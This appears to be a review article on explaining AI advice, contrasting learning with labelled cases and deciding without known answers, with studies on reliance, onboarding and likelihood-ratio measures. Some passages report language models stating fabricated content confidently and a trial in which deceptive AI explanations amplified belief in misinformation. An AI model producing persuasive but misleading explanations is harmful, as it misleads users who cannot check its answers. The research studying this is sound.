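# Explaining AI advice when the user cannot know whether the advice is correct

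## Learning from an AI and deciding with its advice

AI systems that identify images, score risks or answer questions often give reasons why an answer might be correct. A system's *recommendation* is the answer or action it proposes for one case. An *explanation* is anything meant to give such reasons, whether it appears with the recommendation or in its place. People use explanations in two different situations. In the *learning setting*, a person practises on cases and sees the correct answer to each. In the *decision setting*, a person has to act on a case, with the AI's advice, before knowing the correct answer.

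Suppose a trainee with a bird survey team opens a photograph of a small greenish-brown warbler on a training site. The caption gives the species as chiffchaff, which an expert confirmed from the bird's song. An AI has added that the legs are dark, whereas the very similar willow warbler usually has pale ones. The trainee looks at the legs and learns the rule. A year later the same person, now a surveyor, uploads a photograph that nobody has identified. The AI answers "chiffchaff" and adds that the legs are dark.

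The line about the legs has hardly changed, but the surveyor needs more from it than the trainee did. The trainee already knew the species from the song and only had to absorb the reason. The surveyor doesn't know the species, and so needs to know whether the legs are really dark or just in shade, and how many willow warblers have dark legs too, since some do. If the AI had guessed willow warbler instead, it might have produced an equally smooth sentence about the length of the wings, so a reason is useful to the surveyor only if it bears on whether the conclusion is true.

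Even for the trainee, the label confirms only the species, not the AI's reason for choosing it. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, argue that explanations between people serve mainly to foster learning, but warn that an explanation can hinder learning when it draws attention to a misleading regularity. If most of the AI's chiffchaff photographs were taken in early spring, it might identify the bird correctly but give bare twigs as the reason, and the trainee would learn a useless rule.

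Philosophers draw a similar line between explanation and argument. In *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, Trudy Govier writes that explaining a claim presumes that people accept it, while arguing for it presumes that they might not. According to teaching notes from Sacramento State, an explanation answers "Why is that so?" and an argument answers "How do you know?" Govier concedes that the same statements can answer both questions. She also warns that when a speaker misjudges the audience and explains a claim they never accepted, they may be lured into supposing that it is true. The surveyor is in much the same position, since "It is a chiffchaff because the legs are dark" is phrased as if the identification were already settled.

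A good explanation can also be poor evidence. Brigandt, in *Why the Difference between Explanation and Argument Matters to Science Education*, gives the example of a genetic mutation that leads to colorectal cancer, but only with a very low probability. If a carrier falls ill, the mutation helps to explain the illness, even though it was not a good reason to expect the illness beforehand. Conversely, a strong reason to believe something may not explain it. In an example that Govier takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, doctors are almost always right when they predict that a child will catch measles, so their prediction is a strong reason to expect measles but doesn't explain it. An AI's track record is the same kind of reason, so a surveyor who learns that the system gets 95 warblers in 100 right has grounds for accepting its answer but no explanation of it.

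### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define a decision task as a set of available actions, the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and a utility function *u(a, s)* that scores action *a* when the true state is *s*. The person choosing does not know *s*. In the paper's example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while doing nothing scores a constant ε between 0 and 1. The biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

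A piece of information *V* is worth what it adds to the expected score of an ideal decision-maker:

value of *V* = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅)

Here *R*(*V*) is the expected score of someone who sees *V* and then picks the best action, and *R*(∅) is the best expected score without seeing *V*. In an invented example, ε is 0.5 and 30 of 100 patients have the disease. Without a test, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.5 per patient. Suppose a test flags 40 patients, 28 of whom are ill. A physician who biopsies only those 40 scores (28 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.58, so the test is worth 0.08 per patient.

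The scheme requires a true state that the person is uncertain about when they choose. The trainee's photograph is already labelled, so there is no such uncertainty, and an explanation has no value for identifying that bird. It could only help with photographs the trainee has yet to see.

Guo and colleagues also prove that if a system computes its explanation from the case and its own prediction, the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner would see the dark legs in the photograph and know exactly what they imply. Real surveyors overlook things and have gaps in their knowledge, and an explanation can help only by making up for that. Whether it does depends on the people using it as well as the algorithm.

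The same person may need help with learning and help with deciding on the same day. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, a 2025 proposal that uses care workers as one of its cases, recommends explanations with a switch between two modes, one for making and justifying a decision under time pressure and another for building skill in quieter periods.

### Reliance and its two errors

*Reliance* means following the AI's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this behavior from trust, which is an attitude, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. *Over-reliance* is following a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this pair to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology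 for automation, which called the two errors misuse and disuse. The errors need to be considered together, because a surveyor who rejects every recommendation never over-relies but also gets no benefit from the AI.

The usual hope in pairing a person with an AI is *complementary performance*, where the two together do better than either does alone. Improving the person's accuracy is not enough to meet this standard. If a surveyor who is right 70% of the time reaches 85% with the help of an AI that is right 90% of the time, the surveyor would have done better still by accepting all of the AI's answers. A weak AI can still contribute to a strong pair. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical image-sorting task in which the AI is right only 10% of the time and a person called Avery is right 80% of the time. Avery can always tell when the AI is right, accepts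 its answer in those cases and works alone on the rest. The expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is right only half the time alone, reaches 55% by the same method. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Blake is still wrong nearly half the time, so good reliance does not guarantee good decisions.

### Kinds of explanation

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 studies of people deciding with AI help and sorted the explanations in them by form. The common forms are easy to picture on the warbler:

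- Feature importance marks how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, for instance by shading the legs in the photograph.
- Similar cases are examples with known answers, such as three earlier photographs of confirmed chiffchaffs.
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the prediction: with pale legs, the system would have answered "willow warbler".
- A prose rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, written by a person or by the model.

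Language models introduced the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, but users often see something else instead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the trace, and that a model can also write a justification after it has answered.

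An explanation in any of these forms is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. People can inspect some simple models directly. For complex models, widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP approximate the model's behaviour from outside, and the approximation can be inaccurate. Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, as when the AI really did rely on the bird's legs but misidentified the bird. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the person check the answer.

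### From opaque specialists to fluent generalists

Many of the methods for explaining AI date from a time when the typical AI system did one job and gave no reasons. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set up a programme to work on the problem. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha describe applications of great benefit that could not explain their decisions to users. Palod and colleagues describe these specialist systems as reliable but opaque, and say the task was to win users' trust by putting the machine's process into human terms. Language models, by contrast, readily explain themselves in plain prose, but neither the answer nor the explanation is guaranteed to be right.

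People had to judge advice of unknown quality before chatbots existed. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, already included "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" among users' questions. Many of the older studies also concerned predictions that even a good model often gets wrong, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. But now anyone can get a persuasive paragraph with little effort. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, which removes one of the cues a reader might have used to tell them apart.

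### Why the correct answer may be unknown

Sometimes the user doesn't know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists incorrect drug dosages among the frequent errors of language models on medical questions, and a patient has little chance of spotting one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that the model's justification is then often the main basis the patient has for judging the answer. Researchers can measure whether the justification helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

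Experts do not always have the knowledge needed to judge an AI's advice either. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which human judgement determines the correct answer, such as whether a picture contains a person, from tasks in which biological or social processes determine it. In the second group, an AI may pick up a pattern that no specialist knows about, and specialists will find it hard to tell whether the pattern is real or a coincidence in the data.

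In other cases the user could find out whether the advice is correct, but checking would take too much time or effort. The surveyor could wait for one warbler to sing, but hardly for each of 400 birds. The effort required varies with the task. The students described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) checked an AI's code by running it, but judged conceptual answers by whether the text "sounded right" against what they already knew. Professional skill does not remove the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues recall the lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up, although looking up cases is ordinary legal work. The big platforms warn users to double-check, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) observes that people often accept incorrect answers anyway. A warning does not make checking easier. An explanation might, and where it does, it allows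 *verification*, which means establishing whether a recommendation is correct with less effort than solving the case from scratch.

The third possibility is that the outcome lies in the future. A loan officer cannot know today whether an applicant will repay, however much skill or time the officer has, and this makes over-reliance hard to define. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, for which the AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the advice relied well in one case and badly in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy. By their definition, a person relies appropriately by following the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than the person would. Their objection to the usual definition is strong for loans but weaker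 for warblers, whose species is fixed before the surveyor decides. Luck also tends to even out over many cases, so counting errors is still a reasonable way to compare two designs, though it is a harsh way to judge one officer on one loan.

Some decisions prevent the decision-maker from learning the outcome. In Guo and colleagues' biopsy example, a physician who decides against the procedure does not observe whether the patient had the disease. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. These decision-makers get feedback on only one kind of advice, so years of experience may not teach them how often the AI is wrong when it recommends doing nothing.

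## Explanations given together with the correct answer

Unlike those physicians and banks, the trainee with the labelled chiffchaff has a correct answer for every case. The trainee still has to learn which features of this photograph will help identify the bird in the next one. The dark legs will help, but the bare twigs behind the bird may not. Learning this from labels alone can take a long time, because any one labelled photograph fits many different rules.

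Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, start from a mathematical model of this kind of learning, which they took from Singla and colleagues. The learner holds one rule *h* at a time and keeps it for as long as the labels agree with it. When a label contradicts the rule, the learner switches at random to another. The chance of picking a given rule depends on *T*, the labelled images seen so far:

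*P*(*h* | *T*) ∝ *P*(*h*) × ∏ *P*(*y* | *h*, *x*)

*P*(*h*) is the probability that the learner would have started with that rule. The product includes only images *x* for which the rule's prediction differs from the correct label *y*. Each of these factors is below one half, and it gets smaller as the wrong prediction gets more confident. A rule that has fitted every label so far is not penalized. If all the training chiffchaffs sit on bare twigs and none of the willow warblers do, "bare twigs" and "dark legs" fit the labels equally well, however many photographs the trainee studies. Shading the legs could separate the two rules after a single photograph.

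To find out which rule a learner has learned, researchers test the person on new images without labels or explanations. If the explanation were still on the screen, the learner could score well by reading the answer off it.

### Early experiments with images

Mac Aodha and colleagues taught workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to classify images in three subjects: five species of butterfly, three kinds of retinal scan and three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 people took part for each combination of subject and teaching method. They guessed the category of 20 teaching images and after each guess saw the correct label, either alone or with a heat map marking the parts of the image that counted towards that category. Then they classified 20 new images with no feedback.

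With randomly chosen teaching images, the heat maps raised average test accuracy from 65% to 67% on butterflies, from 51% to 63% on retinal scans and from 47% to 59% on characters. The researchers computed each map from their image classifier's weights for the correct category, even when the classifier would have chosen another, so every map supported the right answer. Nobody could produce such a map in the decision setting, because the calculation requires the correct answer.

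The choice of images mattered too. Learners taught with the researchers' full method, which picked typical images with compact heat maps, scored 68% on butterflies and 72% on scans. They scored only 46% on Chinese characters, well below learners shown random images with heat maps. The fourth image in the character teaching sequence was an odd-looking example of the character learners had just seen. Most learners got it wrong and later did worse on that character. Accuracy on the characters rose to 65% after the researchers rated the heat maps by hand and rebuilt the method around people's judgements of which characters looked alike.

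Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tried explanations that compare two categories directly. Their method takes photographs of two bird species and searches for the fewest regions to copy from the second photograph into the first to change the classifier's answer. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, it selects the beaks. An ordinary heat map might also highlight the crown and neck, which the two birds share.

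The researchers tested this on 26 graduate students of machine learning. In each session, a student learned to tell two bird species apart from nine training images and then classified five more from memory. Feedback appeared only after a wrong choice. One version only marked the choice as wrong, another included a heat map, and a third, the counterfactual explanation, highlighted the regions that distinguished the two birds. Unaided test accuracy was 71.1% with no explanation, 74.3% with heat maps and 78.8% with counterfactuals.

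The statistical support is weak. Goyal and colleagues put their confidence that counterfactuals beat no explanation at 87%, short of the customary 95%, and their confidence that counterfactuals beat heat maps at 51%. Nine other people, who had no knowledge of machine learning, also scored higher after counterfactuals (72.4%) than without them (61.7%). Together with the larger study by Mac Aodha and colleagues, these results make it likely that people learn more from a label with a good explanation than from a label alone. But everyone in both studies got the label or its equivalent, so the results don't show what people would have learned from the explanation without it.

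### The same explanation with and without the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up as a by-product of doing a task. They gave people identical explanations in two situations: as feedback along with the correct answer, and as support from an AI whose advice nobody confirmed.

Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question turned on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Everyone met eight such facts in three questions each, 24 questions in all, in mixed order. The first question on a fact was a pre-test, after which participants learned only whether they had been right. The second was the intervention, and the third was a post-test with no help. At the intervention, the first experiment compared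 three conditions:

- Feedback only: after answering, the participant saw "Correct" or "Not quite".
- Feedback with an explanation: the participant also saw a sentence such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat".
- AI recommendation with an explanation: before answering, the participant saw a recommended meal and the same kind of sentence, both attributed to a computer system called the Meal Assistant. No feedback followed.

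Each participant completed all three conditions, with different facts in each. Bare feedback was the low baseline because, in earlier research with the same quiz, people learned no more from it than from no feedback.

The researchers measured learning as a normalised change *c* between the share of correct answers before and after:

*c* = (post − pre) / (1 − pre) if post is higher than pre

*c* = (post − pre) / pre if post is lower than pre

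*c* = 0 if they are equal

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5, while someone who falls from 50% to 25% scores −0.5. To measure the immediate benefit of each design, the researchers used the same formula but replaced the post-test score with the intervention score. Each person had only two or three of the eight facts in each of the three conditions, so individual scores are very coarse and the results depend on averages over hundreds of people.

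| Experiment | Condition | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Feedback only | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| | Feedback with explanation | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| | AI recommendation with explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| 2 (268 people) | Feedback only | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| | Feedback with explanation | 0.178 | 0.354 |
| | Own answer, then AI recommendation with explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 |
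| 3 (221 people) | Feedback only | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| | Feedback with explanation | 0.144 | 0.320 |
| | AI explanation without recommendation | 0.422 | 0.342 |

In the first experiment, the AI's help improved people's answers at the time, but they learned no more from it than from feedback alone. People learned significantly more when the same explanations came with the correct answer (0.325 against 0.206), though the effect was small.

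Timing might have accounted for this, since people saw the AI's explanation before committing to an answer and the feedback afterwards. In the second experiment, participants therefore answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation, and could change their answers. Many did, and their final answers were much better than their first ones, but they still learned nothing beyond the baseline. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without working through the reason for it. They also consider whether people pay less attention to an explanation from an AI than to one from a human expert, or treat it as optional, unlike feedback.

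The third experiment gave participants an explanation without a recommendation. They might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and then had to work out which meal this favoured. People learned as much this way as they did from feedback with an explanation, although nobody told them whether their answers were right. The explanations again came from the Meal Assistant, so a general indifference to AI explanations can't fully explain the earlier failures. Gajos and Mamykina had expected this result because of research on navigation. In a study by Dey and colleagues, people who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with and without turn arrows, but learned more about the area without them.

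A replication of the third experiment with new participants gave the same pattern, though the paper reports 300 participants in the introduction and 270 in the results. In the original third experiment, 185 of the 221 participants were paid workers from Mechanical Turk, whereas the first two experiments had relied mostly on unpaid volunteers. All the replication's participants were volunteers, so the learning was not limited to paid workers. No experiment compared the three AI designs directly, only each design with its own baselines. The screen layout also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two.

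Participants who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, learned more from explanations alone (0.388) than those who scored low (0.255). The two groups did not differ significantly when the explanation came with feedback. Supplying the answer may therefore be most helpful to people who would not otherwise work through the reasoning.

The most important limit for the decision setting is that the Meal Assistant was always right, although the instructions warned participants that it sometimes made mistakes. Someone who believed every sentence would have done as well as someone who checked each one against their own knowledge. The experiments therefore measure whether people engage with an explanation, but they can't show whether people would detect a false one. A participant who worked hard to apply a false sentence, such as "Avocados contain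 very little fat", might have learned it just as thoroughly. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge that they don't know how their third design would fare with an AI that makes errors, or whether it would reduce over-reliance. They also tested participants within minutes, on low-stakes questions in which the participants had no special expertise.

*LabelAId* (2024) found a similar lack of extra learning in a real working task. Its system intervenes with AI prompts while volunteers label sidewalk features and problems. From a quiz before the work to one after it, scores rose by 1.31 points among those who got the prompts and 1.35 among those who didn't. Only 17 people got the prompts, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

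### Practising with an AI before relying on it

Helping someone decide well today can conflict with teaching them to decide well later. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, work this out for a doctor who estimates the risk of an infection from test results, while an algorithm chooses which tests to run. Test *i* has a true weight *aᵢ*, but the doctor gives it the weight *hᵢ*. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is

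error = Σ (*aᵢ* − *hᵢ*)² over the tests the doctor uses + Σ *aᵢ*² over the tests left out

In the paper's example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so badly that using it makes the estimate worse. For a single patient, the algorithm's best choice is to order only the other two tests, which gives an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for ordering all three.

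Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. With only two, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to use the first test. By the third patient, the total error is 0.2525 with three tests and 0.2725 with two, so teaching the doctor to use the first test has reduced the total error.

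The argument assumes that the doctor's beliefs become more accurate as the doctor uses the AI. That is reasonable if a laboratory later confirms each infection, but doubtful if nobody ever finds out. The doctor's mistakes while learning can also harm the first patients. Both problems are reasons to have people learn on practice cases with known answers before they make real decisions with the AI. Researchers call this *onboarding*.

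Onboarding can also teach users where the AI tends to be wrong, which is hard to learn on the job. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. On each question, a worker could write an answer or defer, letting the AI answer instead. The AI was simulated to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

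Fifty workers trained with the researchers' method, each answering nine practice questions. An algorithm chose each question to represent a group of similar questions that were all best handled the same way, either by deferring to the AI or by answering alone. After answering, the worker saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the group. Finally, the worker wrote down a lesson, ideally something like "the AI is bad at soccer". In the test that followed, workers could consult their lessons while they answered 15 questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight.

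Half of the 50 workers wrote accurate lessons. Some of the others generalised too far, writing "AI is good at people", for example, when the evidence concerned only musicians. The workers with accurate lessons averaged 62.8 on a 100-point scale for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and the rest averaged 53.5. Careful workers may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly, so the lessons may not have caused the better scores. A second group of 50 practised with examples in which LIME had highlighted the important words. Only 14 of them drew the right lessons, so highlights on individual cases helped fewer workers identify the AI's weak topics than the contrasting examples and word lists did.

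Overall, the workers taught by the researchers' method scored 58.2, about the same as a third group that had no teaching (57.6). The comparison put the taught workers at a disadvantage, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Teaching did help people recognise when to answer for themselves. On the questions they answered themselves, taught workers scored 67.6 and untaught workers 57.6. On the questions they handed to the AI, the taught workers did worse (50.7 against 57.8), and even those with accurate lessons often failed to follow them.

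Mozannar, Lee and colleagues later used real AI models and automated the preparation of the lessons (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). They first collected cases in which people had worked with and without the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words, such as quiet highways at night. In the lessons, participants tried a case from the group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw the description with advice to use or ignore the AI for such cases. The lessons ended by repeating the cases that participants had got wrong.

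One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI was right 78% of the time and people alone 72%, but the AI's accuracy ranged from 90% for images with more than five traffic lights to 62% for images with one to four. Onboarding raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 5.2%. Onboarding had no effect on the other task, which used multiple-choice exam questions with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. People who had no onboarding but were shown the advice to use or ignore the AI during the test became less accurate.

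These results suggest that onboarding works when an AI's errors fall into groups that people can recognise. A surveyor can remember that the system is unreliable on warblers in deep shade, but has no such rule to learn if the errors are scattered. The 2021 study used a simulated AI partly because the researchers had analysed one of the best real models for the task and found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. The lessons are also specific to one model, and a new version may fail on different cases.

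### What people learn from wrong explanations

An explanation can also teach people something false. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a description of each style and classified six photographs as a pre-test. They then classified twelve more in one of four conditions, with 40 people in each: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect explanation. Afterwards they classified six new photographs unaided and described each style in their own words.

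The AI's answer was always correct, even when the explanation was wrong. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones referred to things visible in the photograph, so a glance at the building would not reveal the error, but they justified the answer with features of a different architectural style.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Unaided accuracy afterwards | Change from pre-test, in points | Score for written descriptions |
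|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Answer with wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people with wrong explanations were less accurate than people with correct ones (this effect on immediate reliance is covered in "Experiments in which an AI justifies its own recommendation"). Their unaided accuracy afterwards was also lower, 63.3% against 72.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.085). *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, counted this comparison as support for the hypothesis that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task, but the journal version concludes that the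 data do not support it. Another reason for caution is that the group with correct explanations had scored almost seven points higher on the pre-test, so it improved by only 2.5 points more than the other group.

The written descriptions provide better evidence of harm. Those by people who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6% for accuracy, significantly below the 62.4% for people who had seen the AI's answer without an explanation. Their score did not differ significantly from that of the group with correct explanations or the group without AI. A language model scored the descriptions, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human raters.

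Participants given wrong explanations became better at recognising the styles but described them less well than people who had seen only the answers. A plausible reason for their improvement is that the AI's correct answers worked as labels. Someone who accepts that the styles of twelve buildings have been named correctly can learn from the pictures what each style looks like, and ignore the explanations or absorb them without using them. The descriptions at the start, which participants could reopen during the main task, would have helped too. People using an AI that is sometimes wrong are less protected from bad explanations, because they can't tell which of its answers to learn from.

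The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it shows that the effect outlasted the AI's support but not whether it would last for days or months. Each participant also saw only correct or only wrong explanations, whereas a deployed system would give a mix of both. Other research has looked at cases where the conclusion itself was false. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations led people to believe false information more than they did without any AI.

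## Measuring whether an explanation informs or only persuades

Since a deceptive explanation can make people believe something false, agreement with an AI is a poor measure of whether its explanations help. A useful explanation makes it easier to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, states the condition exactly:

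odds that the answer is right, given *E* = odds beforehand × *P*(*E* | right) / *P*(*E* | wrong)

Here *E* is whatever the person notices about the explanation, and the last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an AI names 70 warblers in 100 correctly, so the odds that an answer is correct are 7 to 3 before a surveyor reads the AI's reason. If the AI gives a plausible reason with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 1.06. A surveyor who reads a plausible reason should then raise the probability of a correct answer from 70% to 71%. If the AI can justify any answer equally well, the ratio is 1 and the surveyor learns nothing from the reason about whether the answer is correct.

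The ratio depends on the reader as well as the text. "The legs are dark" may accompany right and wrong answers about equally often, so a surveyor who only reads the sentence learns little from it. A surveyor who zooms in and sees that the legs are dark learns more, because that observation is more common when the answer is right.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1% but hardly changed the form of the responses. The share that included an explanation fell from 93.2% to 92.4%, and the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning fell from 85.9% to 84.6%.

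These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If the passage changed how many answers were right, but not how often a right or a wrong answer came with coherent reasoning, then about 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones had coherent reasoning, a ratio of 1.12. On the original problems, a reader who sees that the conclusion follows from the steps should raise the probability of a correct answer from 62% to 65%. The estimate is loose because the small drop in coherence could be due to chance.

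The content of the reasoning was much more closely related to correctness. The share of responses whose reasoning matched a verified solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, almost as much as accuracy did. But the language model that graded the reasoning was given the verified solution, which nobody has in the decision setting. Asking for an explanation also raised the models' accuracy by about six points, so an explanation can improve an answer without helping the reader judge it.

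Even an accurate account of the AI's reasoning may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Explanations from methods that analysed the models after the prediction were about equally faithful for right and wrong predictions. When Claude 4.6 explained its own predictions, the explanations were considerably more faithful when it was right, though adding examples to the prompt removed most of the difference. Equal faithfulness helps a developer, who also needs faithful accounts of the model's errors, and the paper treats it as an advantage. But it also means that someone deciding whether to merge two customer records can't take a faithful explanation as evidence that the match is correct.

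### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

People may accept more of an AI's right answers because they have become better at recognising them, or because they have become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

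sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. In the theory, each recommendation gives the person an impression of being right, which is stronger on average when the recommendation is right. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong recommendations, so it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The criterion is how strong an impression the person requires before accepting a recommendation. It is negative for someone who accepts readily and positive for someone who is reluctant.

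If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the right one. With an AI whose accuracy is *a*, the person's final accuracy is therefore

accuracy = *aH* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*)

The table gives an invented example in which an explanation makes people accept more of everything.

| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy with a 70% accurate AI | Accuracy with a 50% accurate AI |
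|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.34 | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| With explanation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.44 | −1.06 | 69.0% | 55.0% |
| Accepting everything | 1 | 1 | none | – | 70.0% | 50.0% |

The explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 15 percentage points and of wrong advice by 30, so people become worse at telling the two apart. Their accuracy still goes up with the better AI, which is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 recommendations from that AI, they accept 10.5 more right ones and 9 more wrong ones, a net gain of 1.5. With the weaker AI, which is right 50% of the time, they accept 7.5 more right ones and 15 more wrong ones, a net loss of 7.5. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the gain and loss balance when 0.15*a* = 0.30(1 − *a*), which gives an accuracy of two thirds. Two research teams could therefore observe identical behaviour and report opposite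 results because one used an AI with 70% accuracy and the other used one with 60% accuracy.

A rise in accuracy therefore does not show better judgement. In the 70% case, people would have been even more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation unread. Their approval is also a weaker sign that a recommendation is right, because only 72% of the recommendations they accept with the explanation are right, compared with 78% without it. Real explanations have had a similar effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that prose explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

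Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens in two-option tasks when people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. If they accept a share *A* of the recommendations at random, their expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*A*

If an AI is 70% accurate, users who cannot tell whether its advice is correct score 50% by accepting half of its recommendations and 66% by accepting 90% of them. Their accuracy rises as they accept more, up to the AI's own 70%.

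In another of their examples, two explanations each raise the accuracy of people's decisions from 50% to 60% with the same AI. One lowers the share of recommendations people accept from 50% to 30%, and all the recommendations they accept are correct. The other raises that share to 90%, and all the recommendations they reject are correct. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy, even though people accept every one of the AI's errors with the second.

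Schoeffer and colleagues also re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw its explanations followed 86% of its recommendations and were right in 61.5% of cases, slightly below the 62.5% expected if they had accepted 86% at random. They rejected correct advice in 10% of all cases and wrong advice in 4%.

Chance can produce apparent complementary performance. If an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations at random, they have an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. In a test of 100 cases with a 60% accurate AI, someone who accepts 95 recommendations at random has a 31% chance of outscoring it. In a small study, people can therefore seem to be correcting the AI when they are mostly deferring to it.

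### When it is right to accept more readily

A lower criterion is not always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the criterion with the highest expected value. The paper's formula is for catching errors. Adapted to accepting advice, the rule is to accept when

likelihood ratio > *P*(wrong) / *P*(right) × *k*

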